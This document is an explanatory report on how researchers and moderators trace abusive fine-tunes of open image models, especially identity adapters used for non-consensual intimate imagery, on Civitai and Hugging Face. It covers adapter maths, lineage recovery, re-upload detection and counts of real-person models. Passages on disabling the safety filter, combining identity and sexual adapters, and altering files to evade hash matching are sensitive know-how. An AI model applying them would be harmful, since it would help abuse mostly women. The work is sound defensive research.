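# Tracing abusive fine-tunes of open image models through public model hubs

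## Open image models, their fine-tunes and the sites that host them

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Skilled users of photo-editing software could fake such images long before AI. Since 2022, AI models that turn a written description into a picture have made this quick and easy. Some of these models are open, meaning that anyone can download one, train it further on new photographs and share the result. Public sites called model hubs, chiefly Civitai and Hugging Face, store and distribute the altered models. The hubs keep a public record of who uploaded each file, which model it derives from and how often it has been downloaded. Researchers and journalists have used those records to trace abusive models.

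The people in the images are mostly women and girls. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm, and a chilling effect in which people withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment. It treats making the image as abuse in itself, as well as distributing it and threatening to make or distribute it to extort money. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), the consequences range from a minor nuisance to suicide or murder, depending on the victim's circumstances and culture. Many of those depicted are not famous and may lack the money to get widely shared images removed.

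### How an open image model works

A text-to-image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion, the model that opened up the field in 2022, follows a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). One network, an autoencoder, learns to compress a picture into a small grid of numbers and to rebuild the picture from the grid. The training program then mixes random noise into the grid, and a second network learns to predict that noise from the noisy grid, the caption and the stage the noising has reached. Training adjusts the second network so as to make the average of

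‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖²

as small as possible. Here ε is the noise, z_t the grid after t steps of noising, y the caption in numerical form, and ε_θ the network's prediction.

To make a picture, a user types a prompt and the program starts from a grid of pure noise. It predicts the noise and removes it step by step, with the prompt steering each prediction. The autoencoder then turns the clean grid into an image. Earlier diffusion models worked on full-size pixels, and the most powerful took hundreds of days of processor time to train. Working on the small grid reduced the computation needed for both training and use. Flux, a newer family of open models from the company Black Forest Labs, uses a closely related method called flow matching. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) explain in *Monet*, a survey of eight model hubs, that this method also works from noise towards a picture.

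Training a model produces weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers for download. Users can then run and change the model on a local machine without the developer's oversight. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) contrasts open models with closed ones, which users can reach only through a website or programming interface that the developer controls.

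Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with a safety filter, a separate classifier that inspected finished images and blocked sexual ones. Because the classifier didn't change the generator's weights, users who downloaded the system could switch off the filter without making the generator any less capable. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls this step trivial. If the developer instead keeps sexual images out of the training data, the user has to train the missing ability back in, which takes more effort.

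On a closed model, the same sort of filter runs on the developer's servers, where users can't access it. The developer can therefore prevent abuse, but may still fail to. In late December 2025, users used the image editor of Grok, xAI's closed model, to make NCII. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

### Fine-tunes and adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a user who wants better pictures of livestock trains a general model on images of cows. The general model is called the base model, and the new one is called a fine-tune. Retraining all the weights produces a checkpoint, which is a complete model file that generates images by itself and is usually several gigabytes.

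Most people take a cheaper route, which came out of work on language models at Microsoft. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the base model's weights as they are and training a small set of additional ones. (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation.) A network keeps its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the network computes with

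W + BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. Training changes only A and B. Since B starts out full of zeros, BA is zero at first, and training begins from the unaltered base model.

A matrix of 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns holds 9,437,184 numbers. With a rank of r = 16, B and A hold 49,152 numbers each. The file of added weights, known as an adapter, stores 98,304 numbers for this matrix, about 1% of the original. Doubling the rank would double the count stored in the adapter.

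A correction of rank 16 cannot express every change that full retraining could make, but Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a trained model to a particular task needs only a low-rank change. They found that in the language model GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. Image makers have since found the method good enough for teaching a model a face or a drawing style.

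Adapters became easy to share because their files are small. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred retrained copies of GPT-3 would fill about 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters would fill about 354 gigabytes. For image models, a typical adapter is a couple of hundred megabytes, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *LoRA*. Anyone who has the base model can keep dozens of adapters on an ordinary disk and switch between them. Training an adapter also takes less memory than retraining the whole model. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that a consumer-grade computer and a small number of photographs are enough to make a model of any identifiable person.

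Adapters therefore make up most of the models on the hubs. Wagner and Cetinic collected records of 231,252 models on Civitai in January 2025, of which 221,304 were adapters and 9,948 were checkpoints. They counted textual inversions, even smaller files that teach a model a new "word", as adapters. Wang and colleagues found a similar proportion among 23,947 models whose uploaders advertised a use, such as copyright infringement, that at least one hub's rules forbid or restrict. Of these, 22,806 were adapters.

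### Three kinds of derivative

A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning another model, adding an adapter to it, merging it with others or compressing it. The three kinds that matter for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) are identity adapters, fine-tunes for sexual content, and general tools.

An identity adapter reproduces the likeness of one real person. Its maker trains it on photographs of that person, and the sample images on its page may be ordinary portraits. Civitai held tens of thousands of such models before it banned them in 2025. Most pages give no source for the photographs, but Wang and colleagues found 16 models of online content creators that, according to their descriptions, were trained on images from the creators' own social media accounts.

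A fine-tune for sexual content improves a base model's rendering of nudity or sex and need not depict anyone real. About three quarters of the models that Wang and colleagues collected offered sexual or nude content. Pornography is legal in only some countries, and the hubs' rules also differ. Even when the output shows an invented person, the training images may come from people who never agreed to their use. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that makers of many pornographic models on Civitai had taken pictures without consent from Reddit communities, including some where people post amateur images of themselves.

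General tools have many uses, most of them harmless. Wagner and Cetinic found that the thirty most downloaded adapters on Civitai included several that sharpen detail or imitate line drawing, as well as openly pornographic ones. Inpainting, in which a model redraws a chosen region of a picture, can remove a stranger from a holiday photograph. It can also be used for nudification, which means using AI to alter a photograph of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed. The maker of an inpainting tool may not have intended that use, and the tool's page may contain no hint of it.

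A user can also combine an identity adapter with an adapter for sexual content. If both fit the same base model, each is a correction to the same frozen matrix W, so a program can load both and compute with W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Hugging Face's guide *Merge LoRAs* presents this as a way to blend styles, which is how most people use it. A user can also apply an identity adapter to a checkpoint already fine-tuned on sexual images.

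In both cases the user combines the files on their own computer. The hub lists a model for making portraits of a real person and a model for making sexual images of no specific person on separate pages, and a moderator who looks at either page alone may find nothing abusive. In 2023 Civitai's rules already forbade sexual depictions of real people, but Gorwa and Veale pointed out that the site made it easy to combine the two kinds of model by hosting both. Wagner and Cetinic observe that the site has no control over what users do with a model once they have downloaded it.

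### The supply chain and the two hubs

Models reach these users through a supply chain that Kamachee and colleagues described for video generators and that image models followed earlier. A developer trains a base model and publishes its weights, which a hub hosts. Modifiers download the model, make derivatives and upload them to the hub, where other modifiers may build on them. Users either download a derivative and run it themselves or use an app built on one, such as a nudification service. Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and hubs as the chain's critical bottlenecks because there are few of them and many users.

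A derivative's lineage is the chain of parent models behind it. Illustrious and Pony, for example, are families derived from Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger version of Stable Diffusion. So many people train adapters on them that the hubs list them as base models in their own right. An adapter for Illustrious has Illustrious as its parent and Stable Diffusion XL further back. Of the models Wang and colleagues studied, 22,135 had a listed base model, and for 17,508 of those it was Illustrious, Pony or one of the early versions of Stable Diffusion.

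Hugging Face is the largest general-purpose hub. It held over 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues studied it, including more than 50,000 that made images from text. It also hosts Spaces, pages where visitors can run a model in the browser without downloading anything. Each model has a repository of files and usually a model card, where the uploader describes the model. Uploaders can require visitors to accept a licence and give contact details before downloading.

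Civitai, which specialises in image generation, opened in late 2022 in Boise, Idaho, as a site for sharing fine-tunes of models such as Stable Diffusion. By 2023 it drew an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month. Gorwa and Veale attribute its success to an interface that displays large sample images from each model and lets users rate, like and comment. They quote Reddit users who preferred it to Hugging Face because they could see at a glance what a model produced. Civitai also let users post bounties, which were paid requests for specific kinds of AI-generated media. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes this system as unusual among such sites.

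The most useful part of either site for tracing a model is the metadata, the information attached to a model or an image. A model page on Civitai shows a title, the uploader's name, tags, a description, the base model, sample images and a download count. It often also lists trigger words, which a user types into the prompt to activate what the adapter has learned.

The sample images have their own metadata, which Wagner and Cetinic could read to find the settings used to make a picture and the models and adapters that produced it, each identified by a Civitai number or by a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. They also found records inside the adapter files, where training software may leave the captions the maker used for the training images.

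Uploaders supply much of this information and can leave it out or misstate it. The base model is the best documented item and is listed for 92% of the models in Wang and colleagues' collection. Only 26 of the 23,947 models, all on Hugging Face, have their training data listed in the field the site provides for it. The records inside the files are also incomplete. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai and could identify the captioning software for about 11,000.

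## Tracing a fine-tune to its base model on Hugging Face

Evidence of a model's parent comes from the uploader's declaration or from the weights. Either is usually enough to identify the model's family, such as Stable Diffusion XL or Flux. Finding the exact parent is harder, especially for adapters.

### The parent that the uploader declares

On Hugging Face, the uploader names the parent model in the "base_model" field of the metadata at the top of the model card. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* lists four relations between a model and its parent: fine-tune, adapter, quantized version or merge. Quantizing stores the weights with fewer digits to save space. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, and the uploader lists all of them. The site infers the relation unless the uploader sets it. Visitors can search for all the declared derivatives of a model.

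The hubs have no mechanism for checking what uploaders enter, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. Errors can be accidental, such as when an uploader names the wrong model or re-uploads someone else's file without its history.

A researcher can draw a family tree of models by following these entries from child to parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg did this for the whole site in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They collected the metadata of 1.86 million models through Hugging Face's API, fetched the model cards one by one, and linked each model to the parents named in its tags. One of their smaller trees begins with a language model from IBM and has 147 members in five generations. The IBM model has eighteen children, only two of which have children of their own.

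Most model families are broad and shallow. The fine-tuning records contained 191,072 pairs of parent and child, but only 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. A few lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations. FLUX.1-dev had the most children of any model on the site.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the metadata of related models. They turned each model's metadata into a list of terms, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how much the lists overlapped. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same model, were more alike than a parent and its child, the opposite of what random copying errors would produce. Siblings seem to depart from their parent in the same ways. The tag naming their shared parent may account for some of the similarity, but the pattern also appeared in the text of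 the model cards. An investigator who finds two similar pages can therefore suspect a common parent, but can't conclude from this that one model came from the other.

In 15% of 320,065 declared inheritances, the child had a different licence from its parent, and the changes were mostly from restrictive to permissive licences. The licence of Google's Gemma language models forbids sexually explicit uses, but the most common replacements on Gemma's derivatives were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such rule. The two licences that Stable Diffusion's developers have used for most versions, both of which restrict use, were also near the upstream end when licences were ordered by the direction of these changes. A permissive licence on a derivative's page is therefore poor evidence of what the original developer allowed, and the parent's page is the place to check.

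Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parents. A parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The models furthest from a well-known developer tend to have the least documentation, although investigators need it most for those models.

### How much of the record is missing

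The trees contain only the relationships that uploaders declared. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) estimated that about 60% of the roughly 800,000 models then on Hugging Face had no usable record of their origin. About 290,000 had no model card. The researchers used a language model to read the other 510,000 cards and found that about 35% held nothing useful about the model's origin.

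Even the informative cards often named only the original base model and left out the intermediate models. After reading 500 of these cards, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen estimated that fewer than half named the immediate parent. That would be at most 165,000 models, or about one in five.

More recently, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models specified a parent, when the site held over 1.5 million. An undated counter on Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a page for browsing declared derivatives, put the share at 38% when the site had about 887,000 models. Both figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to declare. They also cover all types of models. Wang and colleagues found a far higher share, 92%, for image models on eight hubs, probably because an adapter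 is useless to anyone who doesn't know which model to load it on.

For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) paid annotators $25 an hour to document 2,875 of the most downloaded models, including what each was derived from, because Hugging Face's metadata often lacked this information. Manual annotation is feasible for popular models, but an abusive adapter with a few hundred downloads would not be in such a sample.

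Software can also guess the missing entries. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues gave a model the most common value among its siblings. This predicted the type of relation correctly 80% of the time, compared with 61% for the most common value overall. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the fields for licence and method of reuse were empty for language models. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, they trained classifiers to fill these fields from tags and from the settings in the configuration file that a program reads before it loads a model. The approach would be of little help with image models, because they could retrieve a configuration file for only 366 of the 71,427 computer-vision models in their January 2025 snapshot.

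### Recovering a family tree from the weights

Every published model includes its weights, even if its page leaves out other information. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen showed that a three-step method can reconstruct much of a model family tree from the weights alone.

It begins by measuring how far apart two models are. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only slightly, so a child stays close to its parent. For models u and v with L layers, the distance is the average over the layers of the ordinary straight-line distance between their weights:

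d(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖u_l − v_l‖

In a test tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent-child links separating two models. Unrelated models are much further apart, even if they have the same design, so the method first uses that gap to sort a mixed collection into separate families.

Distance has no direction, since u is as far from v as v is from u. To guess which model came first, the researchers use kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie very far from the rest. For a layer whose weights w have mean μ, it is

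E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

where E means the average. The score for a model is the sum over its layers. The researchers found that this score rises while a model learns from broad, general data and falls while it specialises. Their explanation is that general training needs more varied weights, including extreme ones, while a narrow task needs fewer. When one model is a specialised fine-tune of the other, the one with the higher score is probably the parent. When the child is instead a further round of general training, the rule reverses, so the investigator has to know which kind of training took place.

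The last step is to choose the tree. Each possible link from a parent to a child gets a score equal to the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if their kurtosis scores suggest that the child is actually the parent. A standard algorithm then finds the set of links with the lowest total score in which one model is the root, every other model has exactly one parent, and there are no loops.

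Take four models, A to D, all specialised fine-tunes apart from the original, with these invented distances and scores:

| | A | B | C | D | Kurtosis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 4 | – | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 7 | – | 8 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 8 | – | 9 |

The penalty is proportional to the average distance and comes to about 1.2 here. B and D are the closest pair. B has the higher score, so making B the parent of D adds 3 to the tree's total, while the reverse would add 4.2. Making A the parent of B adds 4. D is also fairly close to A, at 5, but it can have only one parent, and B is nearer. The parent that adds the least for C is A, at 6. A is therefore the base model, B and C are its children, and D is the child of B. This tree's total is 13, and the best alternative, such as one with B as the root, totals 14.2.

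Now suppose a hub has deleted B. The same procedure makes D a child of A, the nearest model left, and the output doesn't show that a generation is missing. This matters especially for abusive models because hubs remove some of them while their derivatives stay online. Ogawa and colleagues state that their own method requires the collection to include every model in the tree. A moderator who kept the weights of removed models could restore the link, but an outside researcher would see only the surviving ancestor.

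### How accurate the recovered trees are

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen tested the method on image classifiers. Each of the four main groups contained 105 models in five trees, whose roots were unrelated models with the same architecture. A link counted as correct only if it joined the right two models and correctly identified which was the parent.

| How the models were fine-tuned | Links recovered correctly |
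|---|---|
| Adapters of different ranks | 100% |
| Adapters of the same rank | 96% |
| Retraining of all weights | 94% |
| A mixture of adapters and full retraining | 83–90% |

(For the mixture, the paper gives 90% within each tree and 83% for the whole collection.)

The method did so well on adapters because the researchers measured the distance between two models by the rank of the difference between their weight matrices. Subtracting the parent's matrix from the child's leaves only the adapter's change BA, whose rank is at most r. If two siblings have adapters of rank 8 and rank 16, they differ from their parent by ranks of at most 8 and 16, but may differ from each other by a rank of up to 24, so the smaller rank identifies the parent. When the researchers used the ordinary distance instead, accuracy on the adapters of different ranks fell from 100% to 78%.

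Larger trees are harder. Accuracy was 79% on a tree of 121 models in five generations, and the researchers didn't test anything on the scale of a whole hub. They also told the program how many families to expect, which a moderator with many undocumented uploads would not know.

The paper's one test on image generators used Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, whose model cards describe how each later version was trained from an earlier one. The researchers reversed the direction rule for this test because each version came from a further round of general training. The method got one of the four links wrong, identifying version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 when the two were siblings. Five official releases are a small sample, and they are better documented than almost anything hobbyists upload.

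### Later work on image models

The atlas by Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues maps about 63,000 Hugging Face models with declared parents. The Flux image family is large but has a simple, uniform structure, while the language models, on which most later lineage research has concentrated, form deep trees with many merges and quantized copies. Merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. Adapters made up only about half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their share rose with each later generation, and they were the overwhelming majority for Flux. Short trees make tracing easier because there are few generations to reconstruct, but the growing share of adapters makes it harder, as explained below.

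Weights are not always available, because a website may run a derivative on its own servers and show users only the pictures. Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, developed a way to identify the family of such a model by sending it prompts. They chose descriptions that leave a detail open and rarely occur in fine-tuning data, such as a dangerous animal in a city at night. One family of models may tend to draw a wolf and another a big cat. Fine-tuning on portraits or cartoons changes the style of the picture but seldom changes this tendency.

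The test generated 30 images from each of 42 prompts, used a classifier to sort the animals or objects in them into categories, and compared the results with those of six base models. All 13 variants tested, including adapters, merged models and full fine-tunes, matched the right family. The weakest match was a community checkpoint based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which resembled its own family most closely on an estimated 66% of prompts, compared with 17% by chance. At commercial prices, the images cost about $50 per model.

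A match identifies only the model's family. Lee and colleagues counted Stable Diffusion 1.2 and 1.4 as variants of version 1.5, although both are older, so a match doesn't show which model came first. The investigator must also be able to send the service free text, which a nudification site that accepts only a photograph would not allow. Identifying the family from a picture already in circulation, without access to the model, is even harder.

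Ogawa and colleagues' method can also recover the direction of descent between language models without access to their weights. A model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on, and its descendants inherit the increase. The method identified the right parent 74% of the time in small trees, most of them with seven models, where chance would give about 17%. It needs a list of the possible training tasks and the exact probability of each word, and image services do not return anything equivalent to those probabilities.

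### Why adapters are harder

The perfect score for adapters in the table above applies to complete models, not to the adapter files that people upload. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen compared models whose weights already included the adapter's change. They had W + BA for every model and could subtract one from another. An adapter file contains only B and A, and without W, its distance from a candidate parent can't be measured.

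The file does reveal the design of the model it fits. For each layer it changes, it stores a separate pair of matrices, B and A, labelled with the layer's name. Their sizes give the number of rows and columns in that layer. An adapter for Flux has different layer names and shapes from one for Stable Diffusion XL. Even closely related models can differ in this way. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that adapters for Stable Diffusion XL cannot run directly on SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it.

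Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their shapes. Pony and Illustrious therefore have the same layers as Stable Diffusion XL, and adapters trained on any of the three can have identical shapes. Loading an adapter onto each candidate and comparing the pictures may help, but several related checkpoints may give good results. Unless the training software recorded the base model in the file, the investigator can seldom identify more than the model family. Shapes are more useful for refuting a declared base model than for confirming it. They can show that an adapter labelled as a Flux model is really for Stable Diffusion XL, but not that its maker trained it on Illustrious.

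Knowing the family still makes other tests possible. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for moderators who want to know what an adapter depicts when its description is missing or misleading. The product BA determines which inputs the adapter responds to most strongly, so the program can search for prompts that fall in those directions without generating images. It then generates images from a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter, and picks the prompt for which the adapter produces consistent results that the base model does not. The method requires a compatible base model. Its output is a prompt and some images, so a reviewer must still decide whether they show a real person.

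### Recognising a re-upload

Recognising a file that a hub has already removed is a narrower task, and the simplest tool for it is the file's hash. If a hub keeps the hashes of removed models, it can block an identical copy as soon as someone uploads it, even under a new title or account. The comparison is fast and almost never produces a false match.

Hash matching fails as soon as anyone alters the file. Changing a single weight, editing a note stored in the file or saving the weights at lower precision produces a different hash, although the model's pictures look the same. Ajibode and colleagues draw a parallel with software, where exact copies of a program, edited copies and new code that does the same job each need a different detector.

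For an edited adapter, the thing to compare is the product BA. Comparing B with B and A with A is unreliable, because many different pairs give the same product. Take a tiny example in which B is a column holding 1 and 2, and A is a row holding 3 and 1. Their product is a table with the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). If someone doubles B and halves A, the column holds 2 and 4 and the row holds 1.5 and 0.5. Every stored number has changed, yet the product is the same table, and so is the effect on the base model. More generally, for any invertible matrix G with r rows and columns,

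(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, refers to this property as gauge invariance.

A program can score the likeness of two adapters for the same layer as the cosine of the angle between their products:

s = ⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ / (‖B₁A₁‖ ‖B₂A₂‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A score of 1 means the changes are identical apart from their strength, and a score near 0 means they have nothing in common. Rounding the weights changes the score only a little. The calculation also takes little computation, because the numerator equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ). For two adapters of rank 16, both bracketed products are 16 by 16 matrices, so the program never has to write out the full matrices.

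A large hub would still have to compare each upload with every removed model. *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes an encoder that converts an image adapter into a compact code from its weights alone. A hub could use these codes to pick out a few likely matches, then compare the products in full only for those.

Neither method catches an adapter retrained from scratch on the same photographs. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen fine-tuned one classifier three times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models differed more from one another than from their parent model. A retrained adapter likewise doesn't register as a copy of the removed one, even if both reproduce the same face, so a moderator would need to look at the pictures to catch it.

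### Merged and compressed models

An uploader can also merge an adapter into a checkpoint and publish the result as a single file. That file no longer contains the separate matrices B and A, but an investigator who has the original checkpoint can subtract its weights, W, from the merged weights, W + BA, and compare the resulting product BA with known adapters. If the maker merged several adapters, the subtraction gives only their sum, and separating them is much harder.

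Merging two checkpoints breaks the assumption that each model has one parent. Ogawa and colleagues leave merges out for this reason, and Laufer and colleagues used only the first parent listed when they measured the depth of their trees. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen ran a preliminary experiment with three base classifiers. They averaged each pair, then fine-tuned the originals and the averages five times each. When they compared every merged model with the three original families, they identified both parents every time.

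The candidates in that experiment were unrelated, which made the task easy. Checkpoints that descend from Stable Diffusion XL already share most of their values, so a merged model would resemble many members of the family, including some that its maker never used. Even with unrelated parents, the merged models in one combination had a similarity of 0.98 to one parent and only 0.19 to the other.

Compression does little damage to tracing accuracy. When the researchers quantized half the models in a collection, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, lowered accuracy from 89% to 85% when it removed 90% of the weights. When it removed 99%, accuracy was still 68%, compared with about 5% for guessing. A quantized copy of an abusive checkpoint should therefore remain traceable even though its hash no longer matches the original's.

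In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate an existing one. The new model's weights need not resemble the original's, and if the layers have different shapes, one set of weights can't be subtracted from the other. The method of Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen automatically assigns models of different designs to different trees, so it would not link SSD-1B to Stable Diffusion XL, the model from which it was distilled. Hugging Face's four relation types don't include distillation either.

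### What lineage leaves unknown

Even a complete and correct family tree would not show who made a model. Hubs record an account name, but the account may belong to someone who only copied the file. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking of countries by all-time downloads, the largest entry is "unaffiliated user", at 38.7%, ahead of the United States. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models in convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. The distributor of a file, the person who trained the model and the company that built the base model can all be different, and an investigator can identify at most the base model's developer from the weights.

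Descent is also weak evidence of abuse. FLUX.1-dev has more declared children than any other model, so knowing that an adapter descends from it barely narrows the search. Descent from a checkpoint made for pornography is more informative, but that checkpoint may depict only invented people. Lineage is more useful for tracing training data. As Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues observe, a model implicitly inherits the data of its ancestors, so if someone establishes that a checkpoint's maker used private photographs without permission, the tree identifies the derivatives that inherited the problem. The tree cannot establish whether the maker had permission, because an adapter that an actor commissioned of their own face and one that a stranger made from photographs of the same actor could have the same parent, the same shapes and very similar weights.

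The records also don't show what people did with a file. Longpre and colleagues use downloads as a proxy for use, but they had to discard many because automatic software repeatedly fetches some old models that nobody then uses. The hub's download count rises by one whether someone uses an identity adapter to make a birthday card, uses it to make NCII, or never uses it.

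## Two counts of models depicting real people on Civitai

A model's page often makes clear whom it depicts, though its ancestry reveals little about this. On Civitai, the makers of identity adapters usually put the person's name in the title, and the site flagged models that showed real people. In 2025, two research groups used this information to count such models. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted those tagged "Celebrity", while Wagner and Cetinic at the University of Zurich used the site's flag. Both groups' records run to the turn of the year, a few months before Civitai banned these models, and the two counts must have included mostly the same models.

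Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had studied the site a year earlier in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*. They collected the metadata of all 87,042 models and 2.7 million images on the site up to 15 December 2023. All three groups call any model of a real person a "deepfake" model, whether or not anyone uses it for sexual images. Their counts therefore measure the supply of likenesses, not how much of that supply is used to make NCII, which is harder to determine.

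### Counting by tag and by flag

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's API to collect the metadata of every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". After an initial check, they concluded that almost all of these models were meant for photorealistic images of identifiable people. They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. About 80% also had the tag "LoRA".

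Wagner and Cetinic used the true-or-false field "person of interest" in the same metadata. It was true for 33,804 of the 221,304 adapters on the site, or 15.27%.

The two totals are within 2% of each other, which is good evidence of the scale, but the lists may not contain the same models. An uploader might not think to tag a model of a private person "Celebrity", and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that careless tagging could have led them to include some models wrongly and miss others.

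Other methods give very different totals. In the same data, Wei and colleagues counted 13,516 models using Civitai's flag for real people and 20,490, about 50% more, using a group of 35 related tags. Those tags included "model" and "realism", which can also apply to pictures of invented people. Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people on eight hubs in 2026. They searched for words taken from the hubs' lists of forbidden content, which would miss a page that gives only a person's name. They also collected their data after Civitai's ban, so the difference between 34,439 and 935 reflects both a change in the rules and a change in the method.

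| Study | Records up to | Method | Models of real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Civitai's flag | 13,516 | 15.53% of all models |
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Group of related tags | 20,490 | 23.54% of all models |
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | "Celebrity" tag | 34,439 | – |
| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Civitai's flag | 33,804 | 15.27% of adapters |
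| Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | Keywords, eight hubs | 935 | 3.9% of models offering a restricted use |

The two counts that used Civitai's flag for models of real people are the easiest to compare. The number of flagged models grew two and a half times in thirteen months, but the site grew at about the same rate, so their share of the models it hosted stayed at roughly one in seven.

### What the flag implies about Civitai's knowledge

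Wei and colleagues retrieved the flag in December 2023, about seventeen months before the ban. Whether uploaders or moderators set the flag, Civitai could have run a single database query at any point in those months to learn how many models were flagged as depicting real people and which accounts had uploaded them.

Civitai also rewarded the people who made these models. Wagner and Cetinic describe a "celebrity-creator leaderboard" on the site, which they criticise for covering YouTubers and Instagram users who have little public visual record. They argue that Civitai, though it did not invent the technology, normalised its use on real people and gave users an incentive to continue. That incentive was mainly recognition. Users could also tip creators in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, but Hawkins and colleagues found that all the "Celebrity" models together had earned about 1.5 million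 Buzz, worth roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model.

Civitai's rules at the time allowed models of real people but forbade sexual images of them, so the flag alone doesn't show that a model broke the rules. It also doesn't record whether the person consented or what users did with the file. The flag shows that Civitai knew it was hosting likenesses of real people on a large scale, but not that it knew which of them users were turning into pornography.

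Because of the flag, a record of the models also remained after their pages were gone. After the ban, a reporter used Wagner and Cetinic's data to look for copies elsewhere, which led to 404 Media's article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### Whom the models depict

Of the "Celebrity" models, 6,883 were tagged "female" and 99 "male", but about four fifths had neither tag. Hawkins and colleagues therefore looked up the subjects of the hundred most downloaded models. Ninety-seven showed a woman, one a man, and two mixed groups. Film and television performers were the subjects of 46 models, musicians of 25, performers in pornography of 14, and internet personalities of 13.

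To examine both hubs more closely, they assembled a second collection, of models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in the name. They excluded base models, compressed copies and little-used models (fewer than 250 total downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 a month on Hugging Face). On Civitai they kept only LoRA adapters. They labelled the remaining 15,349 models by hand from their names and descriptions, searching Google for any name in a model's title to check whether it belonged to an identifiable person. They counted an adapter named after a film character as depicting a real person if its sample images were photographic, since it would reproduce the actor's face, but did not count cartoon versions.

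The published total of models depicting real people is 2,083, although the figures for the separate groups add up to 2,081:

| Base model | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96% of the models of real people depicted women, and these accounted for 98% of the downloads on Civitai. The tags and the hundred most popular models show the same pattern, so the finding on gender doesn't depend on how the researchers drew the sample.

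The percentages in the table are less reliable. The Hugging Face column covers models of every type, while the Civitai column covers only adapters, so the gap between the hubs looks wider than it would in a like-for-like comparison. The search by name also misses any adapter whose title gives only the person's name. The sample contains 1,884 Civitai models of real people, about 5% of the number with the "Celebrity" tag. By comparing names, the researchers found 716 possible duplicates between the two hubs in the whole collection. They kept these to measure popularity on each hub separately, so some models may be counted twice.

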